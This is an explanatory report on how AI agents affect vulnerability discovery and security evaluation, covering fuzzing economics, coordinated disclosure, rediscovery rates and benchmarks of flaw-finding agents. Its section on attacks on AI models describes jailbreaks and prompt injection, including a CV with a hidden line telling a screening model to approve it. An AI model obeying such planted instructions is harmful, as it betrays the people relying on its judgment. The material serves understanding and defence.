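# How AI agents could change the pace of vulnerability discovery and security evaluation

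## What vulnerability discovery and security evaluation involve

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner forbids, such as handing over another user's files or running a stranger's commands. Vulnerability discovery is the search for such flaws, by attackers or defenders. Security evaluation measures how well a system resists attack, or how capable an attacker is, under controlled conditions. Until about 2024, skilled people did most of this work, using automated tools for the repetitive parts, but AI agents now do a good deal of it.

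An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state (such as a scanner's output or a stretch of code), chooses an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. The program around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and can noticeably affect how well the agent performs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised one leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by reworking its scaffold without changing the model, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025.

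### The life of a software flaw

Suppose a popular library for opening image files reads each picture's width from the file without checking it. A file with a false width makes the library write outside the memory set aside for the picture. Until the library's maintainer learns of this flaw, it is a zero-day.

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems have achieved in vulnerability research, sets out the usual sequence from there. Someone picks the library as a target and comes to suspect the width field. To confirm the suspicion, the finder builds a proof of vulnerability, an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real. Here it would be an image file that triggers the bad write. The finder then reports the flaw privately. Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainer has an agreed period, commonly 90 days, to release a fix before the details become public. The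 maintainer triages the report by judging whether the flaw is real, whether it is new and how serious it is, then writes, checks and releases a patch. A CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, normally appears at about this time.

The flaw is still present on a great many machines, because every product that includes the library has to adopt the new version and every operator has to install it. Until then the flaw is an n-day, meaning it is public but not fixed everywhere. Earlier research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that companies sometimes needed over half a year to get a client-software patch onto nine in ten of their machines. Some patches also fail to fully remove the vulnerability, as did about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in one study they cite.

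An attack can come at any stage. An attacker may have found the width bug years before the person who reported it, and in older measurements zero-day attacks began an average of 312 days before disclosure. After the fix is released, anyone can compare the old code with the new and find the mistake.

The 90-day period is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the maintainer works on it. That used to be reasonable. One estimate, also in Lbath and colleagues, is that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. The assumption would be weaker if flaws became easier to find. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web, within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed period of secrecy ended. This is only one case, but similar failures can be expected if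 many people use similar agents to search the same code.

### Fuzzing, and the work it left to people

Before agents, the most successful use of automation in this field was fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of generated inputs and watching for misbehaviour. The word dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues used "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to its target. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes the many later designs as a single loop. The fuzzer chooses a configuration, generates inputs and runs the target on them. A program called the bug oracle checks each run for a violation of some security policy, and the fuzzer updates its configurations with what it learned before starting again. Without the oracle, a person would have to check every run, and there may be millions.

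The earliest oracles checked only whether the target had crashed. Crashes are still the usual evidence of a bug, and *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes how tools such as AddressSanitizer make subtler memory errors crash the program too. Without such a tool, the bad write in the image library might go unnoticed.

Random inputs alone rarely reach code deep in a program. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (2021) gives the example of a date field, where even a random string with a two-digit day, a three-letter month and a four-digit year will usually fail the program's first validity check, so the code behind that check never runs. Fuzzers get past such checks by altering valid inputs or by generating new ones from a formal grammar for valid inputs. Using a grammar reaches deeper code but takes far more time and expertise to set up. Many modern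 fuzzers also track which parts of the program each input exercised and use that to choose the next inputs.

People stayed involved at the start and end of the process. Someone usually has to write a harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the software under test, and *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) observes that a human often analyses the output. A crash is only a candidate vulnerability, so the analyst has to work out whether multiple crashes share one cause, whether an outsider can reach the faulty code, and what they would gain by it. Lbath and colleagues explain that triage, proof and repair remained expert work because so many candidates turn out to be false positives.

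Repair is also difficult because no simple check can tell whether a fix is good. A patch that rejects only the width used in the proof file would stop that file from crashing the library and pass every existing test, but leave the cause in place. Whole classes of flaws are also hard for an ordinary fuzzer to detect. For example, a web shop can show one customer another customer's invoices while otherwise running normally.

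Language models could take on this work because they can read code and describe what it is supposed to do. In 2024 they mostly performed single steps inside pipelines that people had designed, such as writing harnesses for fuzzers. By October 2025, on the evidence that Lbath and colleagues collected, agents had found, proved and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. The useful measure of how far to trust a given system's output is the confirmed share, the proportion of reported findings that the recipient or an independent reviewer judges real. It varies widely. Lbath and colleagues cite about 5% for reports to curl, a data-transfer tool, in 2025, and 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library.

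### Attacks on AI models

AI models are themselves targets, and a reusable attack technique is usually more worth finding than a single flaw or successful input. Two common families of technique are jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt that a model's own user writes to get round the restrictions on its output, such as its refusal to help with a crime. Prompt injection exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with trusted instructions, so that the model follows instructions hidden in the untrusted text. Both definitions follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), whose glossary classes jailbreaks as attacks by "the primary user of the system". In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text somewhere the model will read it, without interacting with the system directly.

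*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it. The post compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Programmers solved SQL injection by making databases handle commands and data separately. A language model does not separate them, because it predicts the next token from all the text before it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, only measures that make it less likely or limit the damage.

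Unlike the image-library bug, an attack technique can therefore return after it is blocked, because the attacker can reword the phrase. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a particular jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Bounty programmes, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic described in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* (2025), are an attempt to provide one. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot recall the copies already in circulation and so cannot patch them.

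Here too, researchers measure success in different ways. One measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. Another is the effort needed to find a working attack. AISI tested two systems released six months apart for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request. Jailbreaking the earlier system took ten minutes of expert time and a technique that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique.

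### How a security evaluation is built

The basic unit of security evaluation is a test case, which consists of a prepared target, a goal and an automatic check of success. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one example, Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built. The target has separate corporate, management and research sections with fairly serious defences. The goal is to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows machines, starting from one computer with no login. The check is whether the attacker recovers the stored, scrambled form of one particular administrator's password. This check is convenient because a script can do it instantly, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would have spotted the intruder, and nobody was watching the network.

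A raw score means little without a baseline, and a common one is the time humans take to do the same work. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI timed experts as they completed over a third of the tasks in its narrower test suite, and used expert estimates for the rest. From these times it calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes at 80% success, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task. The limit matters because AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the capability it measures and the speed at which the frontier seems to move.

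Evaluations come in several formats, which become less useful over time in different ways. A benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks, often capture-the-flag puzzles in which the solver must extract a hidden string. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and good for comparing models until they saturate, meaning that systems score too high for the results to distinguish between them. AISI's suite was close to that point by May 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate any time horizon.

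A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or measuring attacks, and it tests whether an attacker can carry out a long series of steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, in which the attacker must steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so that an agent that gets halfway still earns a score. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved to its own ranges because public puzzles were too simple, unrealistic and poor at representing defensive monitoring. In July 2026 AISI said its ranges still lacked, among other things, active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. Replacement ranges are also slow to build. Zero Energy took five months, and AISI expected no 2026 model to solve it, but Engadget's *OpenAI's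 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it was solved on the first attempt.

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The target is usually the real product, the attackers may try whatever they like, and the output is mainly a list of weaknesses rather than a score. The results apply only to the version tested. Once the owner changes the defences, rerunning the old attacks shows only whether the old weaknesses are still fixed. OpenAI, for example, uses jailbreaks from earlier testing periods as regression tests on newer models. Testing whether a new defence works requires an adaptive attack, which a person or an AI system has to design against that particular defence.

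### Five meanings of "pace"

Claims that AI is speeding up security work can refer to at least five different measures of speed, which don't necessarily change together. In 2026 the number of public CVE records more than doubled, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time to fix or the time to attack.

The number of flaws found per month is the most visible measure of pace and the easiest to misread. It rises when agents get better, but also when more people search or when a vendor starts publishing flaws it used to fix quietly. The counts come from public records and reports from real search campaigns, and theories of search address how long a rise can last before the easy flaws run out.

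Cost per confirmed finding is closer to what most people mean by a more capable searcher. It is the total spend divided by the number of confirmed reports. If a campaign costs $10,000 and yields 100 reports, each real finding costs about $103 when 97% are confirmed and $2,000 when 5% are. In the second case, the finder's spend also leaves out the time the maintainer spent reading 95 worthless reports. Controlled experiments are the best source for this measure because the experimenter knows the budget and often the right answers. Experiments in which agents invent attacks on AI models provide a rough counterpart, the effort per working technique.

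The time from report to fix depends far more on maintainers than on finders. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, the yearly median for this time stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The median covers only fixed cases, so it needs to be read alongside disclosure programmes' counts of unfixed reports.

The measured time from disclosure to attack depends heavily on the starting point. Among flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median gap between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The security firm Mandiant counts from the patch to the first observed attack, and its estimated mean for 2025 was minus seven days, because attacks on zero-days precede the patch. The main evidence for these measurements is records of exploitation, which omit unnoticed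 attacks.

The time until a test saturates concerns evaluators most directly, and it depends on how much harder the test is than what current models can do. AISI estimated in February 2026 that models' time horizons on its test suite had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model with a one-hour horizon would reach 12-hour tasks in about 17 months. It would take about 29 months at the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated in November 2025. Two models released after the February estimate improved even faster than the 4.7-month rate. Adding tasks twice as long as the current longest keeps a test useful for one more doubling time, which is under five months at the February rate. The measured lifetimes of past tests are relevant to estimating how long new ones will last. Experiments in generating test cases automatically also matter, because saturation is a smaller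 problem when a replacement test takes days to build instead of months.

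## Theories of how search effort turns into discoveries

If a software vendor doubles its spending on searching for flaws, it will usually find far fewer than twice as many. How many fewer depends mainly on how much the remaining flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and on whether the extra money buys more of the same search or a different kind.

### More of the same search

The clearest result comes from fuzzing. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. It found that the time needed to find a given set of bugs is inversely proportional to the number of machines, so doubling the machines halves the time. But finding linearly more new bugs within a fixed time requires exponentially more machines.

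Suppose each doubling of the number of machines adds 10 bugs. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so it adds about 66 bugs. Going from one machine to two adds 10 bugs with one extra machine, while going from 50 to 100 takes 50 extra machines to add the same number. Finding another 66 would take another hundredfold increase, to 10,000 times the original number of machines. If the price of a run halved every year, a team with a fixed budget could double its runs each year, but each doubling would add only 10 bugs.

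Böhme and Falk explain this by treating a fuzzer as someone drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back. If a random input triggers bug *i* with probability $p_i$, the expected number of different bugs found after *n* inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

If each input has probability $p_i$ of triggering a bug, the bug is very unlikely to turn up while the number of inputs, *n*, is far below $1/p_i$, and almost certain to once *n* is far above it. A one-in-a-million bug therefore needs about a thousand times as many inputs as a one-in-a-thousand bug. If bugs are spread about evenly across orders of magnitude of rarity, each doubling of *n* finds roughly the same number of new bugs. Böhme and Falk simulated a distribution of this kind and got curves much like the ones they had measured. The rule does not hold when all the bugs are equally hard to find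 or only one is left. If one hard bug remains, a second machine roughly doubles the chance of finding it.

The study has limits. Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the time stamps of recorded runs. This assumes that machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead, so real clusters should do worse. Much of their data is on how much code the fuzzer reached, and far less is on actual vulnerabilities. For some programs, adding machines helped even less than the rule predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, coverage unexpectedly picked up again late in the run, so a plateau doesn't prove that a fuzzer has found all it can.

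Groups of people seem to run out of bugs more slowly than simple fuzzers do. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery rate as falling with a power of time, $R = C\,t^{-\alpha}$, where *C* is roughly the initial rate and α measures how quickly the search gets harder. At α = 1, the total number of finds grows with the logarithm of time, as in Böhme and Falk's rule. Experiments with simple fuzzers gave values between 2 and 4, so doubling the elapsed time cuts the discovery rate to a quarter or less. For the participants in a bug bounty programme as a group, α was about 0.4, so doubling the time leaves about three-quarters of the earlier rate, and a search that lasts 100 times as long finds about 16 times as many bugs.

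This is probably because people in a crowd know different things and look in different places, so a bug that is very hard for one person to find may be obvious to another. A thousand copies of one AI agent could behave like the crowd or like a thousand fuzzers repeating one search method, and the difference in the number of bugs found would be large.

### When agents escape the curve

A better searcher doesn't automatically avoid diminishing returns. In the formula for *S(n)*, doubling every $p_i$ has almost the same effect as doubling *n*. An agent twice as good as its predecessor at finding every kind of bug would therefore add 10 bugs in the earlier example, and one a thousand times as good would add about 100. To add many more, an agent has to change which bugs are easy to find.

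An agent that reads the code can find some bugs in far fewer tries than random fuzzing. Suppose an image library makes a faulty write only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. A fuzzer that fills the field at random will hit that value about once in 4.3 billion tries, whereas an agent can see the comparison in the source and put the right value in the file. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners whose reactions Böhme and Falk printed, made the similar point that better ways of altering inputs and using feedback can reduce the effort a fuzzer needs to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

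Agents can also look for flaws that an ordinary fuzzer would miss however many machines it had, such as the web shop's exposed invoices.

Rerunning an agent only moves it along the curve. A hundred runs of the same model with the same instructions and code are close to drawing from the urn with replacement, so many of the later runs will find bugs that earlier runs already found. Giving the agent a memory of past runs should reduce this waste somewhat but may not change the shape of the curve, because the fuzzers in Böhme and Falk's experiments already used what they learned from earlier inputs to choose new ones.

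Moving to unsearched code is a cheaper way to keep finding vulnerabilities than continuing to search the same code. Böhme and Falk note that it takes relatively few resources to find most of the vulnerabilities in a program that nobody has fuzzed before. The first campaigns with a new kind of agent have the same advantage on almost every project, because nobody has searched those projects in quite that way. Their cost per finding is therefore a poor guide to the cost in a tenth search of the same project.

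The cost of checking reports grows with the number of reports rather than with the difficulty of finding them. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, examined an AI-assisted search of the Firefox browser that produced about five submitted reports for every accepted vulnerability. The cost of the search was not public. If it was between $5,000 and $20,000, they calculate, generating the reports cost $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Expert checking, at half an hour to two hours per report, would add another $255 to $2,545. These figures are rough and depend on assumed prices, but they imply that a large part of the total cost would remain even if the search were free.

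### Whether the supply of bugs runs out

Diminishing returns don't show how many bugs remain, or whether fixing them noticeably reduces their number. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2014) asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each fix makes software safer and may remove a flaw that an attacker was already using. An attacker can switch to another flaw if they are plentiful, which Schneier thought was probably the case. On the Dailydave mailing list, security researcher Dan Geer compared removing one vulnerability from six with removing one from six thousand.

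Ten years before Schneier's essay, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for evidence of depletion in a public database and found very little. The paper tested whether people found fewer vulnerabilities in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, as each one aged. None showed a clear decline. Grouping vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software showed a significant decline for only one year out of four. Even after pooling the data in a way that exaggerated depletion, Rescorla estimated that half the vulnerabilities would still be undiscovered after about 2.5 years.

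This does not establish that bugs are inexhaustible. Two of the four systems had only 39 and 51 recorded vulnerabilities, so few that random variation could hide a moderate decline. The database also did not reliably record which old versions a flaw affected, although Rescorla argued that such errors would tend to make depletion look faster than it was.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied the question with better data from a single operating system, OpenBSD, whose developers put unusual effort into security. They used its version history to work out when each vulnerability had entered the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The decline was still slow, with the older flaws having a median lifetime of at least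 2.6 years. In an earlier paper, Ozment had predicted from a smaller data set that the flaws would run out sooner.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later paper by Shi, Zou and colleagues, supports the direction of that result. It extends the OpenBSD series to 22 years and adds nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports could mean either that the bugs were running out or that researchers had lost interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server rose and fell in proportion to the number of people committing them. This is consistent with effort driving the count, but a surge in bugs could also lead more people to commit fixes.

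Ozment and Schechter used a statistical model to estimate that searchers had found 67.6% of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities by the end of the study, which implies a total of about 130 in some 10 million lines of code. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, gives a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code, which would mean about 3,400 in the same amount of code. OpenBSD's careful audits could account for part of the gap. But the model extrapolated only from bugs found between 1998 and 2005, so its estimate may leave out bugs that the methods of the time couldn't find.

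Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argued in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (July 2026) that security teams tend to assume tomorrow's discovery rate will resemble yesterday's, until a new technology proves their estimates of how many vulnerabilities remain badly wrong. This happened when fuzzers began using coverage feedback, and in Gaynor's view it is happening again with AI agents. Gaynor proposes removing whole classes of flaw at once. One team with an old web application replaced every hand-built database query with calls to a single safe function, which fixed thousands of vulnerabilities in a week or two and kept them from coming back. A fix like that removes the hard-to-find instances along with the easy ones, so the exponential effort needed to find them no longer matters.

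People also disagree about how long the 2026 surge will last. Lbath and colleagues cite the security engineer Heather Adkins and a report on that year's maintainers summit for the expectation that bugs will run out once agents have searched existing code. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* accepts that the number of bugs is finite, but argues that each more capable model makes it possible to find another layer of flaws. It says this is why years of automated testing never found all the bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE sells AI security tools, so it benefits if the search never ends, but the history it cites is real. People also reported severe bugs in 2026 that were a decade or more old, which suggests that earlier methods had missed a lot.

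Both sides could be right about different things. For example, if developers add 100 findable flaws to a product every year and searchers find and remove a fifth of the stock annually, the stock settles at 500 and the searchers find 100 flaws a year. If agents double the removal rate, finds jump to about 200 a year, then drift back towards 100 as the stock shrinks to 250. The surge ends even though the agents are just as capable, and the software stays safer than it was. A new model that could detect another 1,000 old flaws that earlier agents missed would start a second surge.

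The answer probably also differs between projects. Errata Security (2016), a security blog, proposed that vulnerabilities are sparse but code is dense. Intensive research can make a project such as OpenSSL or the Chrome browser much safer, but there is an enormous amount of other code, and it changes quickly. This view fits the OpenBSD evidence better than either extreme. It also suggests that a shortage of bugs would appear first in the most closely studied projects, while the worldwide count could keep rising for years.

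### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Coordinated disclosure depends on independent rediscovery being rare, and Böhme and Falk's results are discouraging because known bugs are easier to find again than new ones are to discover. An attacker with the same fuzzer and twice the machines would find the same bugs in half the time.

The 5.7% yearly estimate for privately held zero-days comes from Ablon and Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. At a constant rate, the chance of rediscovery within a 90-day disclosure period would be

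$$1 - (1 - 0.057)^{90/365} \approx 1.4\%$$

A vendor with 100 unfixed reports could expect one or two of them to leak in this way. At a yearly rediscovery rate of 50%, the same formula gives about 16 of the 100. Nobody has measured a rate that high across software in general, but if agents made rediscovery common, keeping a flaw secret for 90 days would quickly become less useful.

The real rate varied over time. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk in the first 90 days was below 1%. CyberScoop reports 40% after 14 years, whereas a constant rate of 5.7% a year would give about 56%.

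RAND's figure may also understate how often different people find the same flaw. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out to The Intercept (2017) that RAND counted only rediscoveries that became public. If two governments had secretly found the same flaw, RAND would not have counted it. The flaws also came from one small private collection, which may not have been typical.

Rescorla's paper assumed that any remaining vulnerability was equally likely to be the next one found. Simon (2004) disagreed in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, saying that long experience suggested the bugs Simon found were often the ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that few people had studied. Simon's objection looks stronger with agents, because two human experts at least have different training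 and habits, whereas two companies may be running the same model with much the same instructions. In that case, one would expect duplicate discoveries like the three reports of one PHP flaw in October 2026.

How much this matters for disclosure follows from a condition in Rescorla's paper. Let $p_r$ be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, $C_{pub}$ the cost of the attacks that follow publication, and $C_{priv}$ the cost of attacks while only the attacker's circle knows about it. Reporting the flaw, which in Rescorla's model leads to publication, lowers the expected damage only if

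$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If secret and public attacks would do equal damage, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only when the chance that someone else will rediscover it exceeds one half. Rescorla thought the chance was much lower and doubted that routine bug-hunting was worthwhile. Agents that make rediscovery likely would reverse that conclusion, but they would also make it more dangerous to leave a reported flaw unfixed for three months. Valsorda (2026) argues that changed conditions have ended the old bargain in which maintainers gave reporters prompt attention in return for scarce insight and confidentiality.

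### Estimating the remaining stock from overlap

Rediscovery is useful for estimating how many bugs are left. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing what share of the next catch is marked. Bug hunters can do the same with two independent searches by checking what share of the bugs found in the second were also found in the first.

Suppose one searcher finds 100 bugs in a program, another finds 80, and 20 appear on both lists. The second searcher found 20 of the first one's 100, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all the bugs, its 80 finds imply a total of 400:

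$$N \approx \frac{100 \times 80}{20} = 400$$

Together the two searchers found 160 different bugs, so about 240 remain.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but two agents built on similar models will tend to find the same bugs and miss the same ones. If they shared 50 finds instead of 20, the formula would give a total of 160. They would have found 130 different bugs between them, so the team would conclude that only 30 were left, even if the true total was still 400. Searchers who divide the code between them overlap less than chance would predict, so the formula overestimates the total.

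Even with independent searchers, the formula underestimates the total when some bugs are much harder to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 easy bugs, each of which a searcher has a 90% chance of finding, and 900 hard ones with a 1% chance each. Two independent searchers would each find about 99 bugs and share about 81. The formula would estimate a total of 121, but the program contains 1,000. If difficulty varies as much as Böhme and Falk's results imply, a large overlap mainly shows that nearly all the easy bugs have been found. Comparing an agent's finds with those of a fuzzer or a human auditor is a better check than comparing two agents, because bugs that are hard for one are more likely to be easy for the other.

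## Controlled tests of agents that look for software flaws

Nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so counting the flaws an agent finds doesn't show how many it missed. Experimenters can address this by testing agents on flaws that people have already found and fixed, by planting new ones, or by giving agents and people the same target and comparing their results. They can also set a fixed budget to measure what an agent finds for a given amount of money.

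### Reusing old flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) turned 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects into a test that Anthropic and other developers now run on new models. In the main task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the source code from just before it was fixed. The description is typically about 24 words and covers things like the flaw's type, cause and rough location. The agent must then build a proof of vulnerability. It can run the program on its attempts and revise them, for up to 100 rounds in the main experiments. An attempt succeeds if it crashes the old version of the program but not the fixed one.

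Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9% of the tasks, the most of any model running without extended reasoning. Running the whole set cost about $3,000, or $2 per task. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 solved 22.0% of a random sample of 300 tasks. Scores then rose quickly. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. By May 2026 a Microsoft system called MDASH had reached 88%, according to the wiki page *CyberGym Benchmark*. The security company Forescout saw a similar rise in its tests of 50 models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that every model Forescout tested in 2026 could complete its basic vulnerability research tasks, whereas 55% had failed a year earlier.

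CyberGym scores measure how well an agent can reproduce a flaw it already knows is there. When Wang and colleagues withheld the flaw's description, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from about 9% to 3.5%. Agents got no credit for finding a different flaw in the same code, so the lower figure isn't quite a discovery rate.

To test whether agents could find new flaws, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on current versions of 431 projects without describing any flaws to them. GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with four in common. GPT-5 had also done better at reproducing old flaws on CyberGym, so they concluded that the benchmark is a reliable guide to real-world ability. They may be right, but a comparison of only two models can't establish this.

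The choice of flaws also limits what CyberGym can show about discovery. The flaws all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, so a fuzzer had already triggered every one. They are also all memory-safety flaws, so the set leaves out flaws like the web shop's exposed invoices.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives agents less help and harder targets. Its 344 flaws come from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the components that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The agent gets the source files to examine, the class of flaw to look for and the kind of error to expect, but no description of the flaw itself. It has 90 minutes per flaw and may not use a fuzzer.

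The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 58% of the tasks at $19.23 per solved flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold cost $71.58 per solved flaw. It ran out of time on 208 of the 344 tasks but solved most of those it finished, so a longer time limit could have narrowed the gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives later scores on the same benchmark of 79.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

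The rule for judging success affected some results more than the choice of model did. GPT-5.5 crashed the old version of Linux in 116 of the 137 kernel tasks, but some of those crashes came from unrelated bugs, and manual review accepted only 106. A rule like CyberGym's, which also required the fixed version to run cleanly, would have accepted just 52. It rejected many valid proofs, sometimes because the official fix had left a related bug that still caused a crash. Switching from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the number accepted by manual review from 72 to 106. Lee and colleagues instead used a language model to weigh the evidence from each run. Across all the agents, it missed 13 of 464 real successes and counted four failures as successes.

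Because the true number of flaws is known here, these results also allow a rough check on using overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. On SpiderMonkey, GPT-5.5 solved 46 tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 29, with 20 in common. The fish-counting formula estimates about 67 flaws from these counts, but there were 104. On V8 it estimates about 54, but there were 103. The comparison is loose because the agents worked on one assigned flaw at a time rather than searching freely. Still, both estimates are too low, as one would expect when some flaws are much harder than others.

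### Planting new ones

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 48 scored challenges, which were built from 24 real open-source projects and contained 63 known flaws. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted most of the flaws, writing them by hand and modelling them on old ones, so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training. In 16 challenges a system had to search a whole project, and in the other 32 it had a specific code change to examine. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

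In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a system earned points for each proof of vulnerability and could earn more for a patch, which had to remove the flaw without breaking the program. Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws, although the challenges and some of the rules differed.

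DARPA's average cost of $152 is per competition task, not per flaw found. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, every successful proof, patch, assessment of a report or bundle of related findings counts as a task. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real. This is high partly because the teams often found the same flaws and the spending also covered patching.

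To see how much of this needed AI, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Java inputs tend to follow more complicated rules, and some of the flaws made programs hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle poorly. The comparison favored fuzzing because the researchers ran the fuzzers only on harnesses they knew could reach a planted flaw. The results suggest that the language models helped most with Java.

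The teams' scores are a poor guide to their agents' security skills. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori also lost second place because of a penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

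### Agents and professionals on the same network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents the same target, a university's live computer science network with about 8,000 machines. Each professional received a student-level account, a flat fee of $2,000 and up to 10 hours to work. The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and a separate module checks their findings before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted. The researchers checked the reports with the university's IT staff.

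| Participant | Reports | Valid reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 61.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

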